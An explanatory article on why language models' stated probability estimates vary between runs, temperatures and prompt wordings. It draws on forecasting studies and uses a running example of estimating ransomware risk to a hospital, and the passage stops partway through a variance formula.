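# Prompt sensitivity and sampling variance in language-model probability estimates

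## What is a model's stated probability, and why does one question get many answers?

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next, picking one, and repeating the process. If someone asks it how likely an event is, the continuation will usually contain a figure, such as "about 20%", which is the model's stated probability. Researchers have begun to collect stated probabilities the way they collect the judgments of experts, but sending the same question twice can produce two different figures. Rewording the question, asking the model to answer as a security analyst, or giving it the same evidence in another order can also change the figure.

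Take a question from AI risk assessment:

> A criminal gang attacks a regional hospital with ransomware. The gang has unrestricted use of an AI system that can solve every exercise in Cybench. What is the probability that the gang locks the hospital's patient records?

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and Cybench is a set of 40 hacking exercises for testing AI systems. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) opens with a simpler version of this hospital question, without the AI system. The condition about the AI system follows *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how an attacker's chances change when the attacker uses an AI system that can solve a given exercise and all the easier ones.

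Language models already answer questions of this kind. Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts and supply estimates for nine models of cyberattack, though they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the 22 specialists at a workshop distrusted the practice because it was new and unvalidated, but that there was still strong interest in testing it as a substitute for scarce human experts.

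### How the number comes about

A prompt is the text that someone sends to a model, including the question, the instructions and any background. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the next token. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the computation. A run is one complete answer by one model to one prompt.

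A setting called temperature controls how random each draw is. It divides the scores before the formula turns them into probabilities:

P(word i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of word i and T is the temperature. If two words have scores one unit apart, the higher-scoring word is 2.7 times as likely as the other at T = 1, 7.4 times at T = 0.5, and 1.6 times at T = 2. At temperature 0, the program always picks the highest-scoring word. Temperature acts on single words, so how much it spreads the final stated probabilities depends on how those words affect the text that follows.

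Many models write out some reasoning before giving a figure, and researchers often ask them to. Murray and colleagues gave the model a baseline figure in their prompt, then asked it to break the hacking exercise into steps, make a first estimate, and analyze how uncertain that estimate was before giving a final answer. The final number therefore depends mostly on the text that precedes it.

An early random word can therefore change the final estimate a lot. Suppose the reasoning on the hospital question begins "Of all ransomware", and the next word is about equally likely to be "attempts" or "intrusions". Attempts include every malicious email that a clerk deletes, so the base rate (the share of comparable past cases that ended the same way) is low, say 5%. Intrusions are cases in which the gang is already inside the network, so the base rate is far higher, say 40%. If each run then raises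 its base rate by half to account for the AI system's help, one ends at 7.5% and the other at 60%, even though the reasoning after the fourth word may be sensible in both.

These figures are made up, but the mechanism has been studied. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, call such points forking tokens. At each token in an answer by GPT-3.5, they swapped in other likely tokens, let the model finish the text many times from there, and compared the final answers. In their illustration, a model asked who the British head of state is answers Queen Elizabeth if its reasoning puts the current year at 2021, and King Charles if it puts the year at 2024. On one quiz question, the correct name was the most common final answer until token 34, where the answers abruptly converged on a wrong one. Some forking tokens were punctuation marks.

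GPT-3.5 is several generations old, but *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) studies forks in newer reasoning models on competition mathematics, where the forks tend to fall on variables, digits and operators. In *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), a small Llama model working on a school maths problem puts a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then leaves the birthday host out of its count. When "invited" replaces the comma, the model counts everyone. The researchers produced the second version by altering the model's internal activity, so the example shows that a fork can change the answer, but not how often random sampling would pick "invited".

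Most random choices are harmless, too. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) notes that a model can assign similar probabilities to "company" and "company's" without any effect on the answer, and that the reliable way to find the words that do affect it is to let the model finish from each alternative and compare the results. None of these experiments elicited a probability, so how much stated probabilities vary between identical runs must be measured separately.

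One case from risk estimation shows how much the starting quantity matters, although ambiguity rather than chance determined it there. Lorenz and Fritz gave simulated experts a briefing on ransomware that listed the share of victims who pay (30%) and the amount they pay when they do ($550,000). The task concerned the amount, but in each of two panels, four of the five simulated experts started from the product of the two figures, $165,000, and the panels' estimates of damage with AI help were below the baseline without it. After the researchers specified which quantity they meant, the GPT-5.1 panel stayed within 6% of the human experts' median.

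### Next-word probabilities and the share of "yes"

A stated probability is a piece of text, and it is easy to confuse with the probabilities that the model assigns to its next words. If the model has already written "roughly one chance in five, or", it assigns a probability close to 100% to "20" as the next token. That probability applies to the wording, and the stated risk to the hospital is still 20%. Bigelow and colleagues note that the last tokens of an answer are nearly fixed by the text before them, so their probabilities don't show the earlier points where the answer could have gone another way.

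Some research uses both quantities to measure a model's confidence. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) asks models to rate likelihood from 1 to 10, and separately averages the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that disagree about which kind of measure better matches how often the answers are right, and shows that the result can depend on how researchers set up the comparison.

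Someone could also ask the hospital question in yes-or-no form 200 times and count the answers. If the model states 30%, the number of "yes" answers will probably not be close to 60. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 runs. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

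A higher temperature would not have helped. On some of their tasks, the top two words' scores differed by at least 14. By the formula above, a gap of 14 needs a temperature of about 17 to yield a 70/30 split, and the maximum setting was 2. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with probability 45%, and it answered "1" in only 2 of 100 runs. Raising the temperature to the maximum changed almost nothing, and seven other models behaved similarly. In *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat answered "heads" to every coin-flip prompt, though with only five samples per prompt.

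These tests told models to answer at random, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so applying the results to yes-or-no forecasts is an inference. The results are still reason enough not to read 200 identical "no" answers as a risk of zero.

### What can change while the question stays the same

Two answers to the hospital question can differ because of any of the following.

| What changes | Example | Is it still the same question? |
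|---|---|---|
| Run | Send the identical prompt again | Yes |
| Temperature | Raise it from 0.5 to 1 | Yes |
| Wording | Write "likelihood" for "probability" | Yes, if the new words ask for the same quantity under the same conditions |
| Persona | Add "You are a malware analyst" | Yes, if the persona brings no new facts and the prompt still asks for a best estimate |
| Order of evidence | Describe the hospital's backups before the gang's record | Yes, unless the order itself carries information, as in a timeline |
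| Model | Send the prompt to another company's model | Yes, but a different source now answers it |

A workable test is whether a well-informed person would have to give the same answer to both prompts. If so, a difference between the model's answers comes from how the question was asked and is not evidence about hospitals.

The test is harder to apply to changes in wording. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a new piece of information about an everyday scene, introduced with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 combinations of model and settings, the first wording moved the stated probability 2.0 to 8.9 points further in the expected direction. Some of that gap is legitimate because the two prompts supply different evidence, and a careful person would also discount hearsay. Similarly, changing "attack" to "attempted attack" in the hospital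 question may change which cases count.

### Percentage points, log-odds and the Brier score

A rise from 20% to 30% is an increase of ten percentage points, but a relative increase of 50%. Writing "the risk rose by ten points" therefore avoids the ambiguity of "the risk rose by 10%".

Percentage points are misleading for small risks because they treat all parts of the scale alike. A move from 1% to 2% doubles the expected number of locked hospitals, whereas a move from 50% to 51% hardly changes it. Log-odds reflect this difference. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. They rise by 0.70 (from −4.60 to −3.89) when p goes from 1% to 2%, but by only 0.04 (from 0 to 0.04) when p goes from 50% to 51%, so the first move is about 18 times as large on the log-odds scale.

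The Brier score can be calculated only once outcomes are known. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who says an attack has a 20% chance of success scores 0.04 if it fails and 0.64 if it succeeds. If the forecaster says 20% for two attacks and one succeeds, the average is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

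### One number from an interested party

Suppose a company that sells the AI system asks a model the hospital question five times and gets 12%, 18%, 20%, 25% and 31%. It announces that a leading model puts the risk at 12%. A campaigner who wants the system off the market gets the same five answers and announces 31%. Both quote the model accurately, but both are engaged in single-run shopping, which means making several runs, with the same or different prompts, and reporting only the one whose answer suits the reporter. The five answers average about 21%, so each party has shifted the figure by nine or ten points, and a reader who sees only one number can't tell. In general, how far a reporter can expect to shift the figure depends on how widely the runs scatter and how many the reporter makes.

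Risk models can magnify the effect. Murray and colleagues treat an attack as a series of steps that must all succeed, and multiply the steps' probabilities. With five steps, lowering each estimate from 80% to 70% roughly halves the attacker's overall chance of success, from 33% to 17%.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, want such risk models to support claims like 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion, which can then be compared with limits set by regulators or developers. Developers have some freedom in how they produce these estimates, because the European Union's Code of Practice asks them for "state of the art" risk modeling but, as Jackson and colleagues observe, does not define the term.

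An ordinary forecast can eventually be checked against what happened. "Will a hospital in this region report a ransomware attack before 31 December?" has an answer in January, and someone who keeps publishing whichever model runs suit them will tend to get a poor Brier score. The hospital question, by contrast, asks for a rate under stated assumptions and has no date on which it resolves. Lorenz and Fritz point out that any single event fits a wide range of underlying rates. If one such attack takes place, it is only one and a half times as likely to succeed under a rate of 30% as under a rate of 20%. Telling the two rates apart with the customary 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 140 comparable attacks, and the AI systems and the hospitals' defences would change in the meantime. Estimates of catastrophic risks are even harder to validate,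 because the outcomes that could validate them are the ones they are meant to help prevent.

Testing a procedure on related questions with known answers gives some evidence that it works. Lorenz and Fritz had models predict the success rates of AI agents on hacking benchmarks, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average. But such tests don't show whether a published figure came from a typical run of the procedure or from the most convenient one.

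Preregistration addresses that gap. It is a public, dated commitment to the prompts, model, settings and analysis, made before the reported runs. Jhang did much of this, fixing the hypotheses, the smallest effects worth counting and the rules for missing answers before the main runs. A preregistration for the hospital question would specify the model, its temperature, the full text of every prompt, the number of runs and how to combine them. The company could still publish its 12%, but it would have to publish the other four answers with it.

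## How much does the answer change when the same prompt is run again?

The company's five answers to the hospital question ran from 12% to 31%. Their standard deviation, roughly how far a typical answer falls from the average, is about 7 percentage points. The answers were fictional, but their spread is realistic. In experiments from 2025 and 2026 with AI forecasting systems, the standard deviation over runs of an identical prompt (σ_S) was between 4 and 14 points across whole sets of questions, and nearly 20 points on one kind of question.

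Only some of these experiments measured σ_S directly. More often, researchers publish the accuracy of a single run and of an average of several, and σ_S has to be worked out from the difference.

### From a gain in accuracy to a spread

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which several copies of a language model each search the news and forecast the same event separately. To see how many copies were worth running, they collected 50 forecasts for each of 1,610 questions from a prediction market (an exchange where people bet on future events). They then drew smaller groups at random from each set of 50 and scored each group's average forecast. The Brier score improved sharply as the groups grew from one forecast to five, but only modestly from five to 15.

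They ran a separate test on questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters. One randomly chosen forecast per question had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the mean of ten scored 0.1140. The median of the ten scored 0.1138, so the method of combining hardly mattered. The Brier score is in squared units, so even the small improvement of 0.0042 from averaging can come from a wide spread among the ten forecasts.

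For one question, let m be the average that the model's answers would approach over very many runs, and let y be the outcome (1 or 0). A single run gives m + e, where e is a random deviation that averages zero and has variance σ_S². The expected squared error of a single run is then

E[(m + e − y)²] = (m − y)² + σ_S²

An average of n independent runs has the same m, but the variance of its random part is only σ_S²/n, so its expected squared error is

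(m − y)² + σ_S²/n

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the gain from averaging:

gain = σ_S² (1 − 1/n)

The term (m − y)² cancels, so the formula works even if the model is badly wrong about the event. Alur and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who says 0% or 100% at random. That forecaster scores 0.5 on average, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The difference of 0.25 equals the variance of the random answers.

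The formula also accounts for the results on the prediction-market questions. Averaging five runs gives 80% of the gain from averaging unlimited runs, ten runs give 90%, and 15 give 93%. Choosing one forecast from the group works less well than averaging. When Alur and colleagues had a language model read ten forecasts and pick the best, its picks scored 0.1191, compared with 0.1199 for forecasts chosen at random.

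### Spreads implied by published scores

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, using GPT-5.1 with a web search tool on 1,587 ForecastBench questions that postdate the model's training data. The last column below comes from applying the formula to the two scores and is not a published result.

| Test | Brier score, one run | Brier score, mean of ten runs | Implied σ_S (points) |
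|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues | 0.1182 | 0.1140 | 6.8 |
| The same test, with their other single-run score | 0.1199 | 0.1140 | 8.1 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.1517 | 0.1417 | 10.5 |

If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a spread of 7 points means two runs of the same prompt differ by about 8 points on average. With a spread of 10.5 points, they differ by about 12.

Part of this spread comes from differences in the evidence each run finds rather than from the model's reasoning. In both systems, the model searches the web separately in each run, and Alur and colleagues note that these searches can diverge considerably. They trace the instability to runs that miss a key piece of information, runs that rely too heavily on a wrong base rate, and occasional outliers. A model given the hospital question with a fixed briefing cannot miss an article through a poor search, so its answers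 may vary less.

Luck also affects these estimates, because a single run can land closer to the outcome by chance. Alur and colleagues describe the forecasts that scored 0.1182 and 0.1199 as the same baseline, yet the gap between those scores is 40% as large as the 0.0042 gain. For Yuan and colleagues' estimate, a rough calculation from the number of questions and the size of the errors gives a plausible range of 7 to 13 points.

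The formula also averages σ_S² over all the questions, which gives extra weight to the volatile ones. If nine questions in ten had a spread of 3 points and the tenth had a spread of 20, the formula would return about 7. A result of 7 points could therefore mean that most questions are fairly stable and a few are very unstable, and someone who asks a single question doesn't know in advance which kind it is.

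Small risks need separate treatment, because a forecast of 1% has little room to move in percentage points. A spread of 7 points around 50% is about 0.28 in log-odds. If the spread in log-odds were the same for small risks, which is only an assumption, a forecast of 1% would vary by about 0.3 points, more than a quarter of the forecast.

### A cross-check from opposite questions

Yuan and colleagues also show how to estimate σ_S without using outcomes. They had another model write the opposite of each question, such as "Will the gang fail to lock the records?" for "Will the gang lock the records?" The two probabilities should add up to 1, and the negation error is the average squared difference between their sum and 1. It was 0.0468 for single runs and 0.0112 for averages of ten runs.

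Two things can make the sum miss 1. Each of the two answers varies from run to run, which contributes 2σ_S² if the runs are independent. The long-run averages may also be inconsistent with each other by some amount b, which contributes b². This gives two equations:

0.0468 = b² + 2σ_S²

0.0112 = b² + 2σ_S²/10

Solving gives σ_S ≈ 14 points and b ≈ 8.5 points. So even with unlimited runs, the model might give 20% for an event and 88.5% for its opposite. The 8.5-point excess over 100% comes from how the question is phrased.

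The 14 points are more than the 10.5 from the Brier scores, probably because the model handles the opposite questions worse. A forecaster whose two probabilities always added up to 100% would get the same Brier score on both versions, but GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on the opposites, possibly because a run occasionally answers the original question when the prompt asks for the opposite. If a model correctly states 90% in 19 runs out of 20 but mistakenly states 10% in the other, its answers have a spread of 17 points.

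The variation between runs also depends on the kind of question. Yuan and colleagues used 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 that ForecastBench generates from datasets such as stock prices, and gave the two groups equal weight. The single-run negation error was 0.0773 on the market questions but only 0.0164 on the dataset questions. Even if run variance caused all of the error on the dataset questions, σ_S for that group could not exceed 9 points. For the overall σ_S to be 14 points, σ_S for the market questions must then be at least 18, and their negation error limits it to 20.

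These bounds cover the original and opposite questions together and are subject to sampling error. They are still a reason for caution about the hospital question, which has no published data series that every run could use as a starting point.

### Direct measurements and structured methods

*AuditForecast*, a forecasting method introduced in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), shows smaller spreads. The researchers ran it five times on each of 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The standard deviation of the five answers averaged 4.1 points with GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. It was below 10 points for 94% to 96% of the questions.

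The method leaves the model fewer free choices than ordinary forecasting does. An OpenAI research system was asked whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026, after closing at $297.84 the day before. It answered in prose, first estimating a 30–40% chance from the usual size of daily price moves, then suggesting a baseline of about 50%, and finally settling on 45%. Another run could plausibly have stopped at 30–40%.

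With AuditForecast, the model had to start from a formula. It entered the current price and the stock's volatility (how much the price usually moves in a day) and got 23.6%. It then multiplied the odds by a number for each consideration that the formula had left out:

- 0.85 for weak stock-index futures
- 0.78 for Apple's repeated failure to stay above $300
- 1.12 for good earnings

The result was 19%. The shares closed below $300, although one outcome can't show which method was better.

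These rules still leave the model some choices. On stock questions, it sometimes took volatility from recent prices, sometimes from option prices, and sometimes from both. The multipliers were fairly stable. When the same consideration came up in several runs, its multiplier varied with a standard deviation of 0.074 in log-odds, which moves a 50% forecast by less than 2 points. Most of the remaining spread therefore probably comes from differences in the starting figure and in which considerations each run includes.

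The questions, models and statistic all differ from those in the earlier tests, so it is too early to conclude that structure halves the spread. A plain average of standard deviations gives less weight to volatile questions than the Brier formula does. If nine questions have a standard deviation of 3 points and one has a standard deviation of 20, the plain average is 4.7 points, while the formula gives about 7 for the same runs.

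### How 96% agreement can coexist with a wide spread

Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 play chief financial officers who had answered a business survey, and rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They sent each of 6,075 prompts three times. Differences between survey responses accounted for about 96% of the total variance, and differences between runs of the same prompt for only 4%, which seems to imply almost perfect repeatability.

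The answers are ratings, not probabilities of events, but researchers could calculate the same statistic for forecasts. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) uses it to check a measure of disagreement after European Central Bank press conferences, and defines it as the share of variance in a single draw that reflects real differences between cases:

share = variance between cases / (variance between cases + σ_S²)

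The share can be high because the runs agree or because the cases are very different. Forecasting questions differ a lot, since some events are nearly certain and others nearly impossible. If the stated probabilities in a set of questions have an overall standard deviation of 35 points, a share of 96% leaves 4% of the variance for reruns. The standard deviation across reruns is then 35 × √0.04 = 7 points, the same as in the AIA Forecaster test.

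A high share is useful to someone ranking thousands of companies by optimism, because differences of 7 points between runs would rarely change the ranking much. It helps little when someone needs one number for one hospital, because there are no differences between cases to outweigh the variance between runs.

In the survey experiment, the spread was also small in absolute terms, with an average standard deviation of 2.2 points across runs of the same prompt. This is partly because the prompts included, where possible, up to 12 of the same executive's earlier ratings and the model's own earlier forecasts for that person, with an instruction to treat this history as strong evidence. For an executive who had previously answered 55, 58 and 60, all three runs had an obvious starting point. No comparable list of past answers exists for the hospital question.

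### What temperature does to the spread

In the earlier hospital example, a run that continued with "attempts" ended at 7.5%, and one that continued with "intrusions" ended at 60%. If the choice between those words were the only random one in the answer, the temperature formula would give the results below, depending on how close the two words' probabilities were at temperature 1.

| Temperature | Average answer if "attempts" starts at 51% | σ_S (points) | Average answer if "attempts" starts at 90% | σ_S (points) |
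|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 26 | 13% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 26 | 8% | 6 |
| 0.2 | 31% | 26 | 7.5% | 0.2 |
| 0 | 7.5% | 0 | 7.5% | 0 |

Lowering the temperature quickly suppresses the unlikely word when another word is much more likely. If the words are nearly tied, the spread changes little until the temperature is very close to 0. It is still 24 points at a temperature of 0.05 and 7 points at 0.01. Temperature also changes the average answer, so the means of many runs at 0.2 and at 1 can converge on different numbers. Real answers contain many such word choices, and their combined effect has to be measured for each model and task.

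In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) forecast whether announced company mergers will go through, using a version of GPT-4o that they trained further on past deals. They run the model five times at temperature 0.2 and take the median. All five runs receive the same background research, so differences in web searches do not add to the spread. They do not compare temperatures, so their results don't show how much the low temperature reduces the spread.

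*Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models*, a post on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, reviews a test in which GPT-3.5 answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions at different temperatures. From temperature 0 to 1, the wording of the answers became more varied but accuracy stayed level. Above 1, accuracy fell, approaching zero near 1.6, where the text became incoherent.

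Forecasts may behave differently from multiple-choice answers, because a slight shift in reasoning can move a stated probability by a few points while leaving a multiple-choice answer just as right or wrong. Under the Brier score, any such variation worsens the expected score of a single run, even if the average forecast over many runs stays the same.

### Why temperature 0 is not a solution

The same prompt sometimes gives different answers even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the highest-scoring word. ICLR Blogposts cites tests at this setting in which ChatGPT gave inconsistent results on a significant share of programming problems when the same request was repeated. Prompts that asked the model to reason step by step produced more variation than concise ones. This matters for forecasting because researchers usually ask for reasoning.

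The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model's scores come from a huge number of such additions, and the chips that perform them do not always work in the same order. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied words scores higher, and all the text after that word may then be different.

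The order of the additions also depends on other customers' requests. Companies process many requests together in batches to save time, and the size of a batch can change how the chip groups its calculations. The same prompt can therefore get a different answer when the server is busy. Engineers can prevent this by forcing a fixed order, but this slows processing. In one benchmark described in ICLR Blogposts, a task that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with a first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

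Over weeks or months, the model itself can change. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) cites earlier research that found large differences between two dated versions of the same commercial model. Graham and colleagues warn that the company can replace the model behind the label "gpt-5.4" without notice. They also repeated their study with Gemma 4, which anyone can download and keep unchanged.

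Getting the same answer on every run would not make that answer more certain. In the near-tie in the table, the model gives "attempts" a 51% chance and "intrusions" most of the rest. At temperature 0, the company could run the prompt 200 times, get 7.5% every time, and present the result as stable. At temperature 1, the same prompt would return 60% in about half of the runs.

The model still gives the two readings nearly equal probability, but reruns no longer reveal this. A trivial edit to the prompt that made "intrusions" the more likely reading would change all 200 answers from 7.5% to 60%. A campaigner who wanted the higher figure would therefore gain nothing from extra runs and would try different wordings instead.

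## How much does the wording of the prompt change the answer?

The campaigner can reword the hospital prompt in three ways. The first is a paraphrase, which keeps the same quantity but uses other words, such as "How likely is it that the gang locks the hospital's patient records?" The second is to keep the question and add an instruction about how the model should work, for example by starting from the base rate. The third is a change of meaning, which changes the quantity being estimated, often without anyone noticing, as when "attacks" becomes "attempts to attack".

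In experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, paraphrases and instructions typically moved single forecasts by roughly 5 to 15 points, though some of that movement was probably variation between runs. In the one well-documented case of a misread question, clarifying the wording tripled the estimate.

### Paraphrases

Forecasts of 40% and 70% for the same question can't both be right, whatever the outcome. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this to test forecasts that nobody could score yet. They took 104 forecasting questions, had GPT-4 write three paraphrases of each, and filtered out invalid ones by hand. They then had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answer all four versions several times at temperature 0, and kept the median answer to each version.

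The largest gap between estimates from any two of the four prompt versions averaged 13 points for GPT-4 and 21 points for GPT-3.5. It exceeded 20 points on 12.5% of the questions for GPT-4 and 30.8% for GPT-3.5. For four draws from a bell curve, the largest gap averages 2.06 standard deviations, so these results imply a standard deviation across wordings of about 6 points for GPT-4 and 10 points for GPT-3.5.

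Fluri and colleagues also sent the models one wording four times to check whether chance could explain the gaps. Randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the gaps above 20 points. They then tried to remove the inconsistency by telling the models to rewrite each question in a standard form and answer that version. This didn't help, and GPT-4 had gaps above 20 points on 15 questions, up from 13. This was partly because the models did not rewrite all the versions in the same way.

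To give disagreements about very small or very large probabilities more weight than percentage points do, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, treat the two stated probabilities as prices in a betting market. Suppose a model gives 40% for one wording and 70% for the other. A trader can move both prices to 55.5% and make the same profit whether or not the event happens. Under the market's payment rule, moving a price from p to r pays ln(r/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it does not:

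- If it happens: ln(0.555/0.40) + ln(0.555/0.70) ≈ 0.095
- If it does not: ln(0.445/0.60) + ln(0.445/0.30) ≈ 0.095

The guaranteed profit is the size of the violation. For any two answers p and q it equals

V = −2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

V is zero when the two answers agree. A pair counted as inconsistent if V was at least 0.01, which is about the gap between 50% and 60%. At lower probabilities, a smaller gap is enough to reach that threshold, such as 20% and 28.5%, or 1% and 4%.

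OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini crossed the threshold on 56% of 200 pairs drawn from forecasting-website questions and 53% of 300 pairs drawn from news articles. Its average violation on the website pairs was 0.07, equivalent to answering 37% to one question in a pair and 63% to the other, although a few very large disagreements can raise that average a lot. GPT-4o-mini, which had to give a number without any reasoning, crossed the threshold on only 27% of the news pairs. Reasoning gives an answer more points at which it can diverge, which may explain some of the difference, but the two models also differ in other ways.

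Unlike the older experiment, this one has no comparison with repeated runs of the same wording, and that comparison could change the interpretation considerably. If a model's answers near 50% have a run-to-run standard deviation of 7 points, two runs of an identical prompt will differ by more than 10 points about 31% of the time. With a standard deviation of 10.5 points, they will do so 50% of the time. Both standard deviations come from the forecasting systems described earlier, and nobody has published one for o1-mini on these questions. Its violation rate on pairs of opposite questions was also almost the same (58% on the website pairs), as one would expect if randomness caused most of both. Paleka and colleagues leave measuring each model's own variance to future work.

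A consistent model is not necessarily accurate, because a model that always outputs 50% passes every paraphrase check. Across the models tested, paraphrase violations and Brier scores had a correlation of 0.57 on the website questions but only 0.13 on the news questions.

Newer models have replaced all of these. The closest recent figure, derived above from the work of Yuan and colleagues, is an estimate that GPT-5.1's long-run answers to a question and its opposite miss adding up to 100% by about 8.5 points. Negating a question changes it more than paraphrasing does, so this figure does not directly measure paraphrase sensitivity, but it suggests that newer models still react to how a question is worded.

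### Instructions

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on instructions, a comparison of 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench. The questions resolved in December 2024, after every model's training data ended. The first study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model answered every question once with each prompt, at temperature 0. The researchers preregistered the procedure and the analysis.

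The control prompt only asked for a probability between 0% and 100% in a fixed format. The other 37 prompts added to it or changed it slightly. Some, such as an instruction to reason step by step (chain of thought), came from research on language models. Others, such as an instruction to start with how often similar events have happened, came from research on human forecasters. The table shows the control and six of the others.

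| Prompt | Mean forecast | Mean distance from 50% (points) | Change in Brier score from control | Standard deviation of the change on single forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45.3% | 13.4 | | |
| Echo (repeat the question first) | 44.6% | 13.8 | −0.006 | 0.097 |
| Chain of thought | 43.5% | 17.2 | −0.011 | 0.128 |
| Base rate first | 42.8% | 15.9 | −0.011 | 0.106 |
| Frequency (how many of 100 similar cases?) | 42.7% | 15.2 | −0.014 | 0.114 |
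| Propose-evaluate-select | 47.0% | 17.5 | +0.033 | 0.153 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 19.9 | +0.030 | 0.172 |

Across the 38 prompts, the mean forecast ranged from 42.7% to 47.9%, and the mean distance from 50% ranged from 11.9 to 19.9 points. These ranges are wider than chance would produce. Most of the means are based on about 390 forecasts, so even if every forecast had a random error of 10 points, the highest and lowest of the 38 means would be only about 2 points apart.

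In the main preregistered test, only the Bayesian reasoning and propose-evaluate-select prompts changed accuracy significantly, and both reduced it. Both also produced bolder forecasts than the control, but boldness alone can't explain the drop in accuracy, because chain-of-thought forecasts were also bolder and their accuracy didn't fall.

A simpler preregistered test, which did not account for the tendency of forecasts on the same question or from the same model to resemble each other, also found that the base-rate, frequency and step-back prompts improved accuracy. Schoenegger and colleagues give this test less weight, and their second study supports that choice. In it, they tried 18 longer prompts on the same questions, including combinations of the prompts that had seemed to help, and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. None of the 18 improved accuracy significantly in either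 test after correction for multiple comparisons.

The second study is more useful than the first to someone who wants to get a particular number. Combining the base-rate and frequency instructions gave a mean forecast of 38.4%. A prompt written by experienced human forecasters, which has the model work through odds under several related assumptions, gave 50%. A company could therefore expect a lower figure from the base-rate wording before running the model, and could defend the choice as good forecasting practice. The odds prompt was significantly less accurate than the control (by 0.023 in Brier score), but no outcome on the hospital question would ever show this.

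### Small averages, large shifts

An instruction can change individual forecasts a lot while leaving the average almost unchanged. If it raises one forecast from 20% to 35% and lowers another from 60% to 45%, the average stays at 40%. The last column of the table shows a similar pattern.

To convert that column to percentage points, let p be the forecast under the control prompt, p′ the forecast under the new prompt, and y the outcome. The change in the squared error is

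(p′ − y)² − (p − y)² = (p′ − p)(p′ + p − 2y)

When both forecasts are near 50%, the second factor is close to 1 or −1, so a change of 0.10 in the Brier score corresponds to a shift of about 10 percentage points in the forecast. Most forecasts in the study were fairly close to 50%, so this approximation is reasonable.

The clearest example is the echo prompt, which only had the model repeat the question before answering. It lowered the mean forecast by 0.7 points, but its effect on individual forecasts had a standard deviation of about 10 points. Across all 37 prompts, this standard deviation ranged from 7.0 to 17.2 points, with a median of 11.1. As with the spread between runs, a few unstable questions may account for much of the variation in each prompt's effect.

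The instructions may not account for all 11 points, because each comparison uses two answers, each from a single run, and the same prompt can give different answers even at temperature 0. The answer at temperature 0 can also misrepresent how a prompt usually behaves. In the earlier near-tie between "attempts" and "intrusions", a trivial edit that lowers the chance of "attempts" from 51% to 49% moves the answer at temperature 0 by 52.5 points, but the average over many runs at temperature 1 by only one point.

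The prompt variance σ_P² is the variance, over acceptable prompts for the same question, of each prompt's long-run average answer. A single run of a randomly chosen prompt also includes sampling variance σ_S², so its total variance is σ_P² + σ_S². With one run per prompt, we can estimate only the sum. If the two answers in each comparison vary independently and by the same amount, a standard deviation of 11 points for their difference implies about 8 points (11/√2) for each answer. Those 8 points could come mostly from wording, mostly from chance, or equally from both.

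Repeated runs of each prompt separate the two. The average of R runs of one prompt varies across prompts with variance

σ_P² + σ_S²/R

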